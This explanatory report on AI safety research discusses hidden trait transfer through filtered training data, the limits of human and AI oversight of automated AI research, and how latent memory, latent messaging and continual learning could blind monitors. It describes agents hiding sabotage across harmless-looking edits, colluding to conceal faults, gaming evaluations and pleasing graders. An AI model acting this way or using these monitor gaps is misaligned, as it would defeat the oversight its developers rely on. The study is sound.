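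Feng and colleagues disputed this five months later. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, and when the team tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell as rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction chose cats 87% of the time, while a fully trained student chose them 3% of the time. Full training passed on the trait when there was far more data. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the transfer. Many engineers would expect the opposite, since such penalties are a standard way to limit side effects. Feng and colleagues suspect that the penalties favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to account for its numbers.

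Tang and colleagues used small open models to test how much the shared start matters. They counted a student as affected only if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
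| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, which Cloud and colleagues' experiments had suggested was necessary, but it is usually much weaker. The main Pythia models have 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so greater capability can't explain the effect here, which depends on where the data came from.

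Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction acts like a steering direction added to its activations, and that the student learns to add the same direction on its own. Traits that steering couldn't produce, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, did not transfer, and across traits, the effect of steering correlated strongly with transfer (0.75). Such a link would let developers predict which traits are likely to spread, but Tang and colleagues could no longer detect it after controlling for how strongly the teacher held the preference.

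### Can people fix this by choosing rewards and filtering data?

People still choose the rewards and can still filter the data, and choosing the rewards does give them some control. DeepSeek made its model's reasoning readable again. OpenAI has also rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people), with broad improvements on alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The benefits extended to subjects outside the training data and held up better when prompts urged the model to adopt a bad persona. Results on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

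The o3 experiments make this result less reassuring. A model that had learned to please its grader would also improve on such tests if it believed that graders reward truthfulness. To find out whether a model trained for beneficial traits has learned those traits or has only learned to please its grader, researchers would have to repeat the belief-changing experiment on it.

People can also choose how a model is rewarded without their judgment of particular cases ever reaching it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that people often place an agent in a sandbox where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. The scorer then rewards the agent for completing the task even when a person watching would have wanted it to stop.

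The reply is weaker for data. In the number experiments, the filter already removes everything except numbers, and a person reading what remains would find nothing to object to. Tang and colleagues tested whether the signal lay in how often each number appears. They built new sequences by drawing numbers at random to match the frequencies in the teacher's data. In Pythia models, these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, so a filter that evened out the frequencies might remove much of the signal. In OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%, so most of the signal lay elsewhere.

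Ordinary text gives filters more to detect, but they can still fail. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference for something like the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions. Software and a language-model judge, which is told what to look for, remove every answer that refers to it. The preference still transfers, even between different families of models. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often detect. Better filters might therefore catch this kind of transfer, at least when someone already suspects a particular trait.

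Filtering can even be the source of the problem. In logit-linear selection, the teacher writes nothing. Researchers start with an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and give every pair a score:

w = [log π(r⁺|p,s) − log π(r⁻|p,s)] − [log π(r⁺|p) − log π(r⁻|p)]

Here π is the teacher's probability for an answer, p is the prompt, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and s is the instruction that gives the teacher its bias. The score is high when the instruction makes the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. Training a student on only the highest-scoring pairs can pass on the bias, even though every pair was already in the collection. Developers routinely use models to select training data, so a biased selector could pass on its bias without anyone intending it.

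Feng and colleagues found that this transfer was stronger with a larger β, the weight on staying close to the original model, and did not occur when β was small. Raising β protects against a reward that favors the wrong behavior, but here it strengthened the effect of a hidden bias in the data, so developers can't treat it as a general safety setting.

On-policy distillation, an increasingly common method, leaves even less to filter because the student writes the text itself and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the target animal and related words, but the student still acquired the preference. Also removing animal names from the probabilities reduced the transfer sharply, but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

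Using a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk that a student picks up a trait from data that looks unrelated to it. For a leading developer, this often means using a weaker teacher, because its own best model is often the most capable one available. Developers can also test the student for a suspected trait by training a second student on similar data from a teacher without the trait and comparing the two students. This works even when nobody can find the signal in the data, but developers must already suspect the trait and have a teacher that is free of it.

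## What happens to oversight when AI systems do AI research?

When AI systems do AI research, people can read only a small share of the work and have to rely on summaries, tests and other AI systems to learn what the rest contains. A careful reader can miss a trait hidden in a list of numbers, but even a clearly written research log can go unexamined because nobody has time to read it. Google's figures show that people were still steering most of its code changes in September 2026, but they don't measure how closely anyone checked the results.

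### Fewer readable results and less time to read them

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research, with participants from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the concern about oversight that emerged. Researchers could in principle check everything that AI systems contribute, but they already find it hard to understand fully what today's systems produce. If AI did much more of the research, the process would probably produce fewer results that people can follow, and faster progress would leave less time to study them. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike these effects.

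AI systems that do research may produce fewer results that people can read. Human researchers write memos, comment their code and present their findings because colleagues couldn't otherwise build on the work. Agents that can read raw logs in seconds have less need for such explanations. ASI-ARCH's agents do explain their designs, but researchers instructed them to.

One participant, who worked at a frontier company, told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself. At half an hour each, he would need about twelve working weeks just to read them. Reading them would be worthwhile because a model can learn a great deal from what a reward leaves out.

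People outside AI companies could lose even more oversight than the companies' own staff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected a public release. Twenty of the 25 also called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, the team had invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually worried about the subject or unusually interested in it.

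### Four models of progress

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. They describe four.

| Model | What happens | Human understanding of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI raises research productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times | Drops towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the gains are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off | May drop, but people have time to catch up |
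| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, while others hold back overall progress | People stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | People stay central, but may lose touch with tasks they have handed over |

The points about catching up and losing touch are inferences from the models and were not workshop findings.

A simple equation helps to explain how an explosion differs from a fizzle. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, supposes that AI's research capability C improves at a rate proportional to its current level:

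dC/dt = kC

Capability then doubles every (ln 2)/k. If each advance also raises k, the doubling time shrinks and progress explodes. If good ideas become harder to find, or experiments have to wait for computing power, k falls and progress may fizzle. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the research group Forethought, called limited computing power the strongest objection to an early explosion.

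Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the project would be only ten times faster, because the other 10% would take as long as before.

People can oversee the work while they remain involved, but their review may also be what slows a project most. Suppose review takes 10% of a project's time and AI does everything else 20 times faster. The project now takes 14.5% of its original time, and review accounts for 69% of that. Dropping the review would more than triple the project's speed. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

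A rule that applied to every company would weaken that incentive. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one on 30 November. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next generation.

Researchers may not be able to tell which of the four models is right until late in the process. Toner and colleagues found that people on each side could explain away results that seemed to contradict their view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side could take this as a sign of limited intelligence and the other as a software problem that engineers would soon fix.

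### More than people can read

Lermen argues that people can oversee automated research only through compressed accounts of it, because even if agents wrote perfectly clear English, there would be too much to read. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time could read about one ten-thousandth of that. Lermen takes the speed from a chip maker's report on its newest hardware, so it is probably high for ordinary use.

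The problem remains with much smaller numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second:

1,000 × 50 × 86,400 seconds = 4.32 billion tokens a day

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens. A hundred reviewers can therefore read 16 million tokens a day, or 0.4% of the total, if they work every day and never pause to think about what they read.

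The share would also shrink over time. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If the agents' output grew at that rate, the same hundred reviewers would read about 0.03% of it after two years. The company would need nearly 1,100 reviewers to keep the share at 0.4%.

The main difficulty with summaries is that a reviewer can't check whether one includes what she would have wanted to know without going back to the full record. Their length is less of a problem. No research director reads everything her staff write, and if the hundred reviewers divide their time evenly, they can read about 12,000 words on each agent every day, far more than a manager normally reads about one employee's work.

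Human researchers think differently from one another, which is another safeguard because one may notice what another missed. If the agents and the system that summarises their work are all copies of one model, they may all overlook the same thing. Summaries based on the agents' written reasoning also depend on that reasoning staying informative. Lermen points out that an automated researcher seeking efficiency might itself adopt methods that make reasoning less readable.

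### What sampling, tests and AI reviewers recover

Reviewers who read a small random sample can still find common problems. If they read 0.37% of the pieces of work (the unrounded share in the example) and a fault appears in k separate pieces, their chance of reading at least one faulty piece is:

1 − (1 − 0.0037)ᵏ

The chance that the sample includes a faulty piece is 0.37% if the fault appears in one piece, 50% if it appears in 187, and about 98% if it appears in 1,000. Sampling therefore works well for finding recurring faults but poorly for finding a single act of sabotage. Detection also requires that reviewers recognise the fault and that it is visible within one piece, but an agent could spread a harmful change over twenty harmless-looking edits.

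Tests let people check a result without reading the work behind it. If an agent reports that a new training method improves accuracy, engineers can run the method again and measure the accuracy. Such a check assumes that somebody knew what to test for, and that the system behaves the same way outside the test. The second assumption is becoming harder to rely on. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that probes detected awareness of being evaluated in 29% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, although the model mentioned this awareness in only about 1%.

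AI reviewers can recover much more, because they can read everything. Suppose each piece of work in the example is 4,000 tokens long. The agents then produce 1.08 million pieces a day, and people can read 4,000 of them. If ten pieces a day contain sabotage, people reading a random sample would come across one about every 27 days. Now suppose an AI reviewer flags 90% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 0.3% of the harmless pieces. People could read all of the roughly 3,250 pieces flagged each day, and nine of those would contain sabotage.

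That is a large improvement, but it depends on a very low rate of false alarms. At 1%, the AI reviewer would flag about 10,800 pieces a day, and people would have to leave most of them unread. Even at 0.3%, they would read 360 harmless pieces for every harmful one. Lermen expects false alarms to make people complacent. He also cites research on other kinds of automation, which found that people checked less and less once the first few rounds of output were correct.

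The AI reviewer also has to be trustworthy. A company can measure how often the reviewer catches sabotage that staff have planted, but the rate may be lower for kinds of sabotage they didn't think of. Lermen sees a circular problem, because building a reliable AI overseer is itself one of the aims of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He expects automation to speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. A program can score whether a model solved a coding problem, but researchers have no comparable score for whether a model is honest or would accept correction.

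### How much AI research AI does now

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the most detailed company figures. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says AI is automating some components while people remain involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the report puts AI's share of the lab's production code at over 75%. Code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% of the total in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

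The 88% reflects how much people steered the work, not whether they read the result, so it doesn't measure oversight. According to 虎嗅网, Google counted a change as fully autonomous if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions, and 11.9% of changes qualified. An engineer who sends an agent back five times because a test keeps failing might never look at the code, and one who gives a single instruction might then check every line.

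The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that developers across Google review the AI-generated code. AI's share of new code was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Unless the amount of code or the time spent on review also changed a lot, Google's developers now spend more of their time reviewing AI-generated code.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a *Financial Times* interview on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. 羅 (2026) explains in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* that this can mean helping to write code, design experiments or analyse test results. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would not withdraw human supervision completely. Google could keep that promise and still supervise far less than it does now.

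His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report. Consistent with Amdahl's law, AI could contribute to every new model without making the whole process much faster if training runs still take months and data centres take years to build. Or the acceleration may have come after September, when the report's figures end. A company also has commercial reasons to describe its progress in exciting terms, and Toner and colleagues warn that companies may choose what to disclose with investors in mind.

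Anthropic said AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. 虎嗅网 puts the share at both Anthropic and OpenAI between 80% and 90%. These figures cover only coding, which is one part of research, and a figure comparable to Google's 88% is hard to find for either company. Both companies expect AI to do much more. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

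### The comparison with compilers

Some observers see all of this as ordinary progress in tools. Toner and colleagues report that these observers compare it to modern programming languages, which spared programmers from writing machine code. A program called a compiler translates the programmer's code into machine instructions. Few programmers ever read those instructions, but programmers don't usually feel they have lost control of their software.

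People can oversee work without reading it if they have another good reason to trust it. This works best when there is an exact standard to check the work against. The faster kernel that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini had to produce the same results as the old one, so engineers could compare the two. 虎嗅网 notes that software can also check who won a game or whether a proof is valid, but that there is no such ready-made check for new architectures or choices between competing values.

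Much of the remaining human work is therefore deciding what to ask for and checking whether the result is right. Schillings (2026), in *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, describes a shift from writing code to specifying and verifying it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science, as agents begin to produce more research ideas than people can easily test.

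The comparison between AI agents and compilers is weakest for open-ended research. A programmer's code specifies exactly what the compiled program must do, so a reviewer can check the compiler's output against it. An instruction such as "make the model better at long tasks" leaves the agent to decide which data to use, what to reward and which failed experiments to ignore. Nobody specified those decisions beforehand, so a reviewer can check them only against the agent's own account and the results.

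Compilers have also earned trust in a way that research agents can't easily match. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, and many programmers use it for years, so they find its faults and engineers can fix them for everyone. An agent may respond differently to the same request, and its developer may replace it within months. The agent also helps train its replacement. If nobody notices a mistake in the rewards it designs, that mistake may affect what the next agents learn, and the developer may then use those agents to review the research.

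## Why is safety evidence weaker for an unfamiliar design?

Safety evidence is weaker for an unfamiliar design because much of it comes from older models and may no longer apply. Programmers came to trust compilers through years of use, but a new AI design has no such record. Developers test each new model before release, but they interpret the results using assumptions that researchers checked on earlier models, such as the assumption that a model has to write out a long plan. If the new design might break one of those assumptions, confidence in the model's safety should fall even though nothing has gone wrong.

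### How much confidence a new design costs

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its monitor misses sabotage. Staff instruct a model to attempt sabotage 300 times, and the monitor catches every attempt. The true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which 300 catches in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 1%. The developer can be fairly confident that the monitor misses no more than 1% of this model's sabotage.

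Now the developer adopts a new design. The monitor worked because the old model wrote down its plans, and the engineers see a 20% chance that the new one doesn't need to. If so, they expect the monitor to miss half of the sabotage. The miss rate to plan on is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%

That is about 11%, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so even 3,000 clean trials on the old model would only lower the total to 10.1%. The 20% is a judgement, and the total depends heavily on it. If it were 5%, the total would be about 3.5%.

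Engineers can address this by repeating the trials on the new model. A monitor that misses half of all sabotage would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching ten attempts in a row, so catching all ten would almost rule out the failure the engineers feared.

But this works only if the failure would show up in a trial. Suppose that half of the 20% is the chance of a failure that appears only after months of use. After ten clean trials, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that the monitor has this hidden fault, and the figure to plan on would be 6.4%. More trials of the same kind could not bring that figure below 5.6%.

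Forecasts have a similar weakness. Greenblatt fitted a trend in no-CoT horizons to earlier models. A safety plan based on that trend would have badly underestimated Astra's no-CoT horizon.

### What *Loss of Oversight* found

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how such assumptions could fail. They drew on interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, NGOs and universities, as well as a literature review and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty pathways by which people could lose the ability to audit models, monitor them or investigate incidents.

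The report's main claim is that current oversight rests on "contingent properties" of AI systems, features that today's models happen to have and later ones may lack. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post about the report, gives three examples: today's models reason in text, have a limited ability to game evaluations, and represent information internally in ways people can interpret. The post also says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems.

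The team rated each pathway for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. The team rated it on a scale from British intelligence analysis, on which "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance. Severity has four levels. A pathway at the highest level would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback. These ratings are informed judgements, so they are more like the 20% in the worked example than the 1%, which came from counting.

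Taylor and his co-authors consider each pathway uncertain but expect oversight to degrade overall unless someone intervenes. Both can be true because there are many pathways. If twenty independent pathways each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real pathways are linked, which lowers that figure but makes it more likely that several occur together. Losing one source of oversight would also matter less if the others still worked.

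In a personal comment on the survey, Jordan Taylor called growing capability the dominant problem, because more capable models are better at subverting oversight and do work that people find harder to follow. He described the specific pathways as more acute and potentially more preventable. Three of these pathways would follow directly from a change of architecture, though the survey doesn't attribute most of the danger to new designs.

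### Memories stored as vectors

Agents today usually save their notes as text, which staff can read, search and delete. Future agents might store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers like a model's activations. The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* attributes this kind of change to prioritizing efficiency over interpretability.

The most direct loss would be the ability to check an agent's memory by reading it. Tests of unwritten reasoning would also stop being valid. Opaque serial depth and the no-CoT horizon both depend on a model being unable to carry a long calculation forward without writing something readable. A model that could save an intermediate result as a vector and retrieve it on its next pass could continue the calculation for any number of passes, so both measures would understate what it could do.

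OpenAI's test of secret mathematics would be weaker evidence for the same reason. It relied on Astra having to write out its work. If another model could do that work in a vector memory, the catch rate for Astra would be weak evidence of the catch rate for that model.

Audits before release would also be less informative, because an agent begins them with an empty memory or an invented one. Evaluators can invent a large memory, but it is much harder to imitate months of experience in which each event depended on earlier ones. They could compare invented notes with real ones if the memory were text, but they would need a tool to make that comparison if it were stored as vectors.

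### Messages that are not text

Groups of agents normally send each other written messages. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), researchers are looking for an alternative because text takes a lot of computation to generate, turning activations into words loses information, and natural language is ambiguous and repetitive. In latent communication, agents pass activations directly to one another. *Persistent Latent Misalignment* describes one such method, LatentMAS, which improved accuracy and speed while using fewer tokens.

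A test of a transcript monitor would no longer be valid for such a system. Staff can plant messages in which two agents agree to hide a fault, then count how many the monitor flags. Even a high catch rate would only show that the monitor detects agreements the agents put into words.

Probes are a possible fallback, but most of the evidence for them comes from single agents. Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that linear probes had shown promise for detecting deception by one agent, whereas collusion involves several. A probe that reads each agent separately might miss a plan that is visible only when the agents' activations are analyzed together.

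There is some evidence that existing tools would carry over. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (2026) found that a simple linear method could identify the agents' task and each agent's role almost perfectly from their hidden states. The agents left most of the available space unused. Information about whether an answer was correct was just as easy to find in a single agent working alone. This finding suggests that the agents had not invented their own language and that tools built for the base model are a good place to start.

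However, identifying the task and the sender is much easier than working out what the sender told the others. Agents trained together for a long time might also develop conventions that the base model lacks.

### Weights that keep changing after release

The most basic problem is that when a system keeps learning after release, the model people use is no longer the one evaluators tested. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes frozen systems from three levels of continual learning.

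| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | A model that treats every query separately |
| In-context | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends | A long chat |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | A chatbot's saved memories |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | Across sessions | Methods still in research |

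They describe the system's response to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution:

p(· | z, x)

Here z is the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. A test of a frozen system at release also applies to later use, because z never changes. If the system learns, z depends on everything the system has experienced, so the test covers only the starting value.

Evaluations done before release, including benchmarks and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, therefore stop being valid. Monitors have the same problem because developers calibrate them on those evaluations. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a chain-of-thought monitor might keep flagging inputs that the system has since learned to handle, or miss new faults as the system's reasoning changes.

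The change could come from ordinary use. In one hypothetical example, a medical system learns from empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. In another, an attacker poses as a chemistry student and makes the system less willing to refuse through a series of harmless-looking requests. Conventional training already has similar side effects. When developers rewarded one model for a "Nerdy" personality, it mentioned goblins more often.

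Developers can't run a full set of tests on every copy of a system after every update. Suppose a million users each have a copy that learns separately, and one copy in 1,000 becomes dangerous. If developers chose 300 copies at random to examine thoroughly, they would have only a 26% chance of picking any of the 1,000 dangerous ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting systems learn in a sandbox over many sessions, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. They see two possible obstacles. One is chaos, in which a small difference between two copies, δ₀, grows exponentially:

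δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

A forecast fails sooner when λ is larger, and better measurement helps little. If differences double every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 days.

The other obstacle is that a learning system may settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour. Every copy tested in the sandbox might settle into a harmless pattern, while a deployed copy with unusual experiences settles into a harmful one. Any number of harmless test histories therefore can't prove that no harmful pattern exists, although a single harmful history would prove that one does. Nobody yet knows how common either problem is in real systems. To find out, the paper recommends studying systems that already learn from context and stored memories.

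### Two disagreements among the experts

The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning architectures will become dominant. If these architectures do, AISI expects one of the strongest current sources of oversight to disappear, and every safety argument that relies on reading a model's reasoning would need new evidence.

Public evidence is mixed on whether developers will adopt latent reasoning. The reported use of recurrence in Astra suggests that they will adopt at least a limited form when it saves money. But Coconut did worse than written reasoning on school mathematics, and open models' opaque depth has barely grown. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might decide against a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. That is an easy case because the gain is small. The outcome probably depends on what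 developers would do if latent reasoning brought a large gain, and the Forum describes monitorability as one consideration that others may override.

The experts also disagreed about how common non-human concepts are and how much they matter. This disagreement affects safety evidence because developers train probes on examples labeled with human categories such as "deceptive" or "honest". If a new model's concepts roughly match those categories, developers can fit a new probe to the old examples. Otherwise, the probe may work on those examples but fail on cases that the categories don't cover.

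AlphaZero offers evidence for both sides, since its network held familiar chess concepts as well as new ones that grandmasters could partly learn. An overseer also needs to understand only the concepts in a model that bear on harm. A model whose concepts shift during reinforcement learning is a harder case. Taylor lists this shift among the things he would most like researchers to measure, because it could make interpretability tools harder to build afterwards.

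### Has the evidence carried over so far?

The best reply to the carry-over argument is that AI designs have changed gradually. Most leading models are still transformers, several interpretability tools worked on Mamba with little change, and AI agents have so far mostly rearranged components that people designed. If each new model differs only slightly from the last, a 20% chance that a tested property fails to carry over is far too high an estimate. If the chance were 2%, the figure to plan on in the worked example would also be about 2%, hardly worse than for the old model.

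This reply is right about single steps, and it also explains why who designed a model matters less than how much the design differs from those already tested. A layer that an AI system assembled from familiar parts may need less new evidence than a human invention such as Titans, which retrains its own memory as it runs.

But small risks add up if nobody repeats the tests. After ten changes with a 2% risk each, the chance that the property has failed at some point is 18%, and the figure to plan on is about 10%, almost the same as after one large change. *Loss of Oversight* warns that safety arguments can "silently expire" in this way, and UK AISI notes that developers don't routinely track many of the properties those arguments depend on.

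A good record of safety evidence carrying over between designs is also weaker support than it seems. Even if the evidence had carried over through all of ten design changes, the calculation used for the 300 trials would only put the risk of it failing to carry over at the next change below about 26%. The actual record is not perfect, as Astra's jump in controllability and the December results from Taylor and colleagues show.

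When a design changes gradually, safety evidence stays reliable only as long as testing keeps up with the changes. If AI systems begin to propose most changes to architecture and training, ten small changes that once took several years could happen in a single year, leaving evaluators much less time to check each one.

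## Can new designs be kept understandable, and at what cost?

Developers can make new designs easier to understand than they would be by default, but the method with the clearest results needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. Methods that need less computing power make only part of a model readable, or work only while the model still has to write out its reasoning. Rules could spread the burden across competing companies, but regulators would need a measure of legibility that developers and automated designers can't easily game.

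### Forcing most weights to zero

A neuron in an ordinary transformer is hard to interpret partly because it has thousands of connections and takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers whose neurons have only a few connections each. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number kept until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model cannot easily spread one concept over many neurons.

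The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network held at its average values. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code about equally well.

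The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another takes a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the quoted text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit gives stronger evidence that such explanations are right, because its explanation correctly predicted a failure nobody had seen instead of only fitting known behaviour. The model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. When they tried one, the model closed nested lists wrongly, as did dense models of similar ability.

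The circuits can still misrepresent how the model works. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result and then used the method to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

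Drori also tested sentences about two people, where the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. In the examples used to find the circuits, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could get the right answer by using the second person's name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex. The full model got 81% of those same-sex sentences right, so it can't have been using the method these circuits suggested. The fault lies in how researchers extract the circuits, and sparse training may still be worthwhile.

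The larger obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the computing requirement "terrible" and says the team accepted the downside of having to train the models from scratch in order to get clean circuits.

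A later study, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), used models with about 416 million weights, but even in the sparsest model, about 1 in 10 weights were nonzero. The study therefore doesn't show that the extreme sparsity of the original models can be scaled up.

Gao and colleagues hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close with the other mark. A developer might build a bridged sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, at far less cost than a sparse version of the whole model.

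### Making part of a model readable

Another option is to keep all the weights but let only a few neurons be active at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward sublayer are active for any given token. To test whether the neurons were understandable, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use its description to sort new passages. It sorted 86.6% of passages correctly for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for those of a dense model that predicted text equally well; guessing would give 50%. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide to match the dense model's text prediction.

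Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained finished models to use fewer attention links between tokens (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*). A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of its attention links, while its prediction error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. But the feed-forward sublayers stayed as dense as before, so much of the computation was no easier to understand.

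Steerling-8B is the largest attempt to make a model understandable from the start (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Guide Labs used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, then added a module between the transformer and its final step. The module expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions, many of them from labelled concepts. An engineer can see which concepts made a word more likely, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

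Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models trained at a range of scales, the module reduced performance only slightly, the reduction did not grow with scale, and every measure of legibility improved. Across 835 vision models, by contrast, units became less readable as accuracy rose. Steerling's training rewards the use of labelled concepts, though, so improvement on measures of that use is less surprising than in an ordinary model. The layers that determine which concepts apply are still a large transformer, so the module can show that a concept influenced an answer but not how the model arrived at the concept.

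| Method | Largest model tested | What becomes easier to read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few nonzero weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights at extreme sparsity | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Few active neurons | Five layers | Single neurons | Layers eight times as wide |
| Few attention links | 7 billion parameters | Which tokens influence which | Further training and slightly higher prediction error |
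| Concept module | 8 billion parameters | Which concepts favour each word | About 4% of the parameters and slightly weaker predictions |

So far, the methods that work on larger models leave more of the computation unexplained. None of these models is close to the frontier.

### Paying for written reasoning

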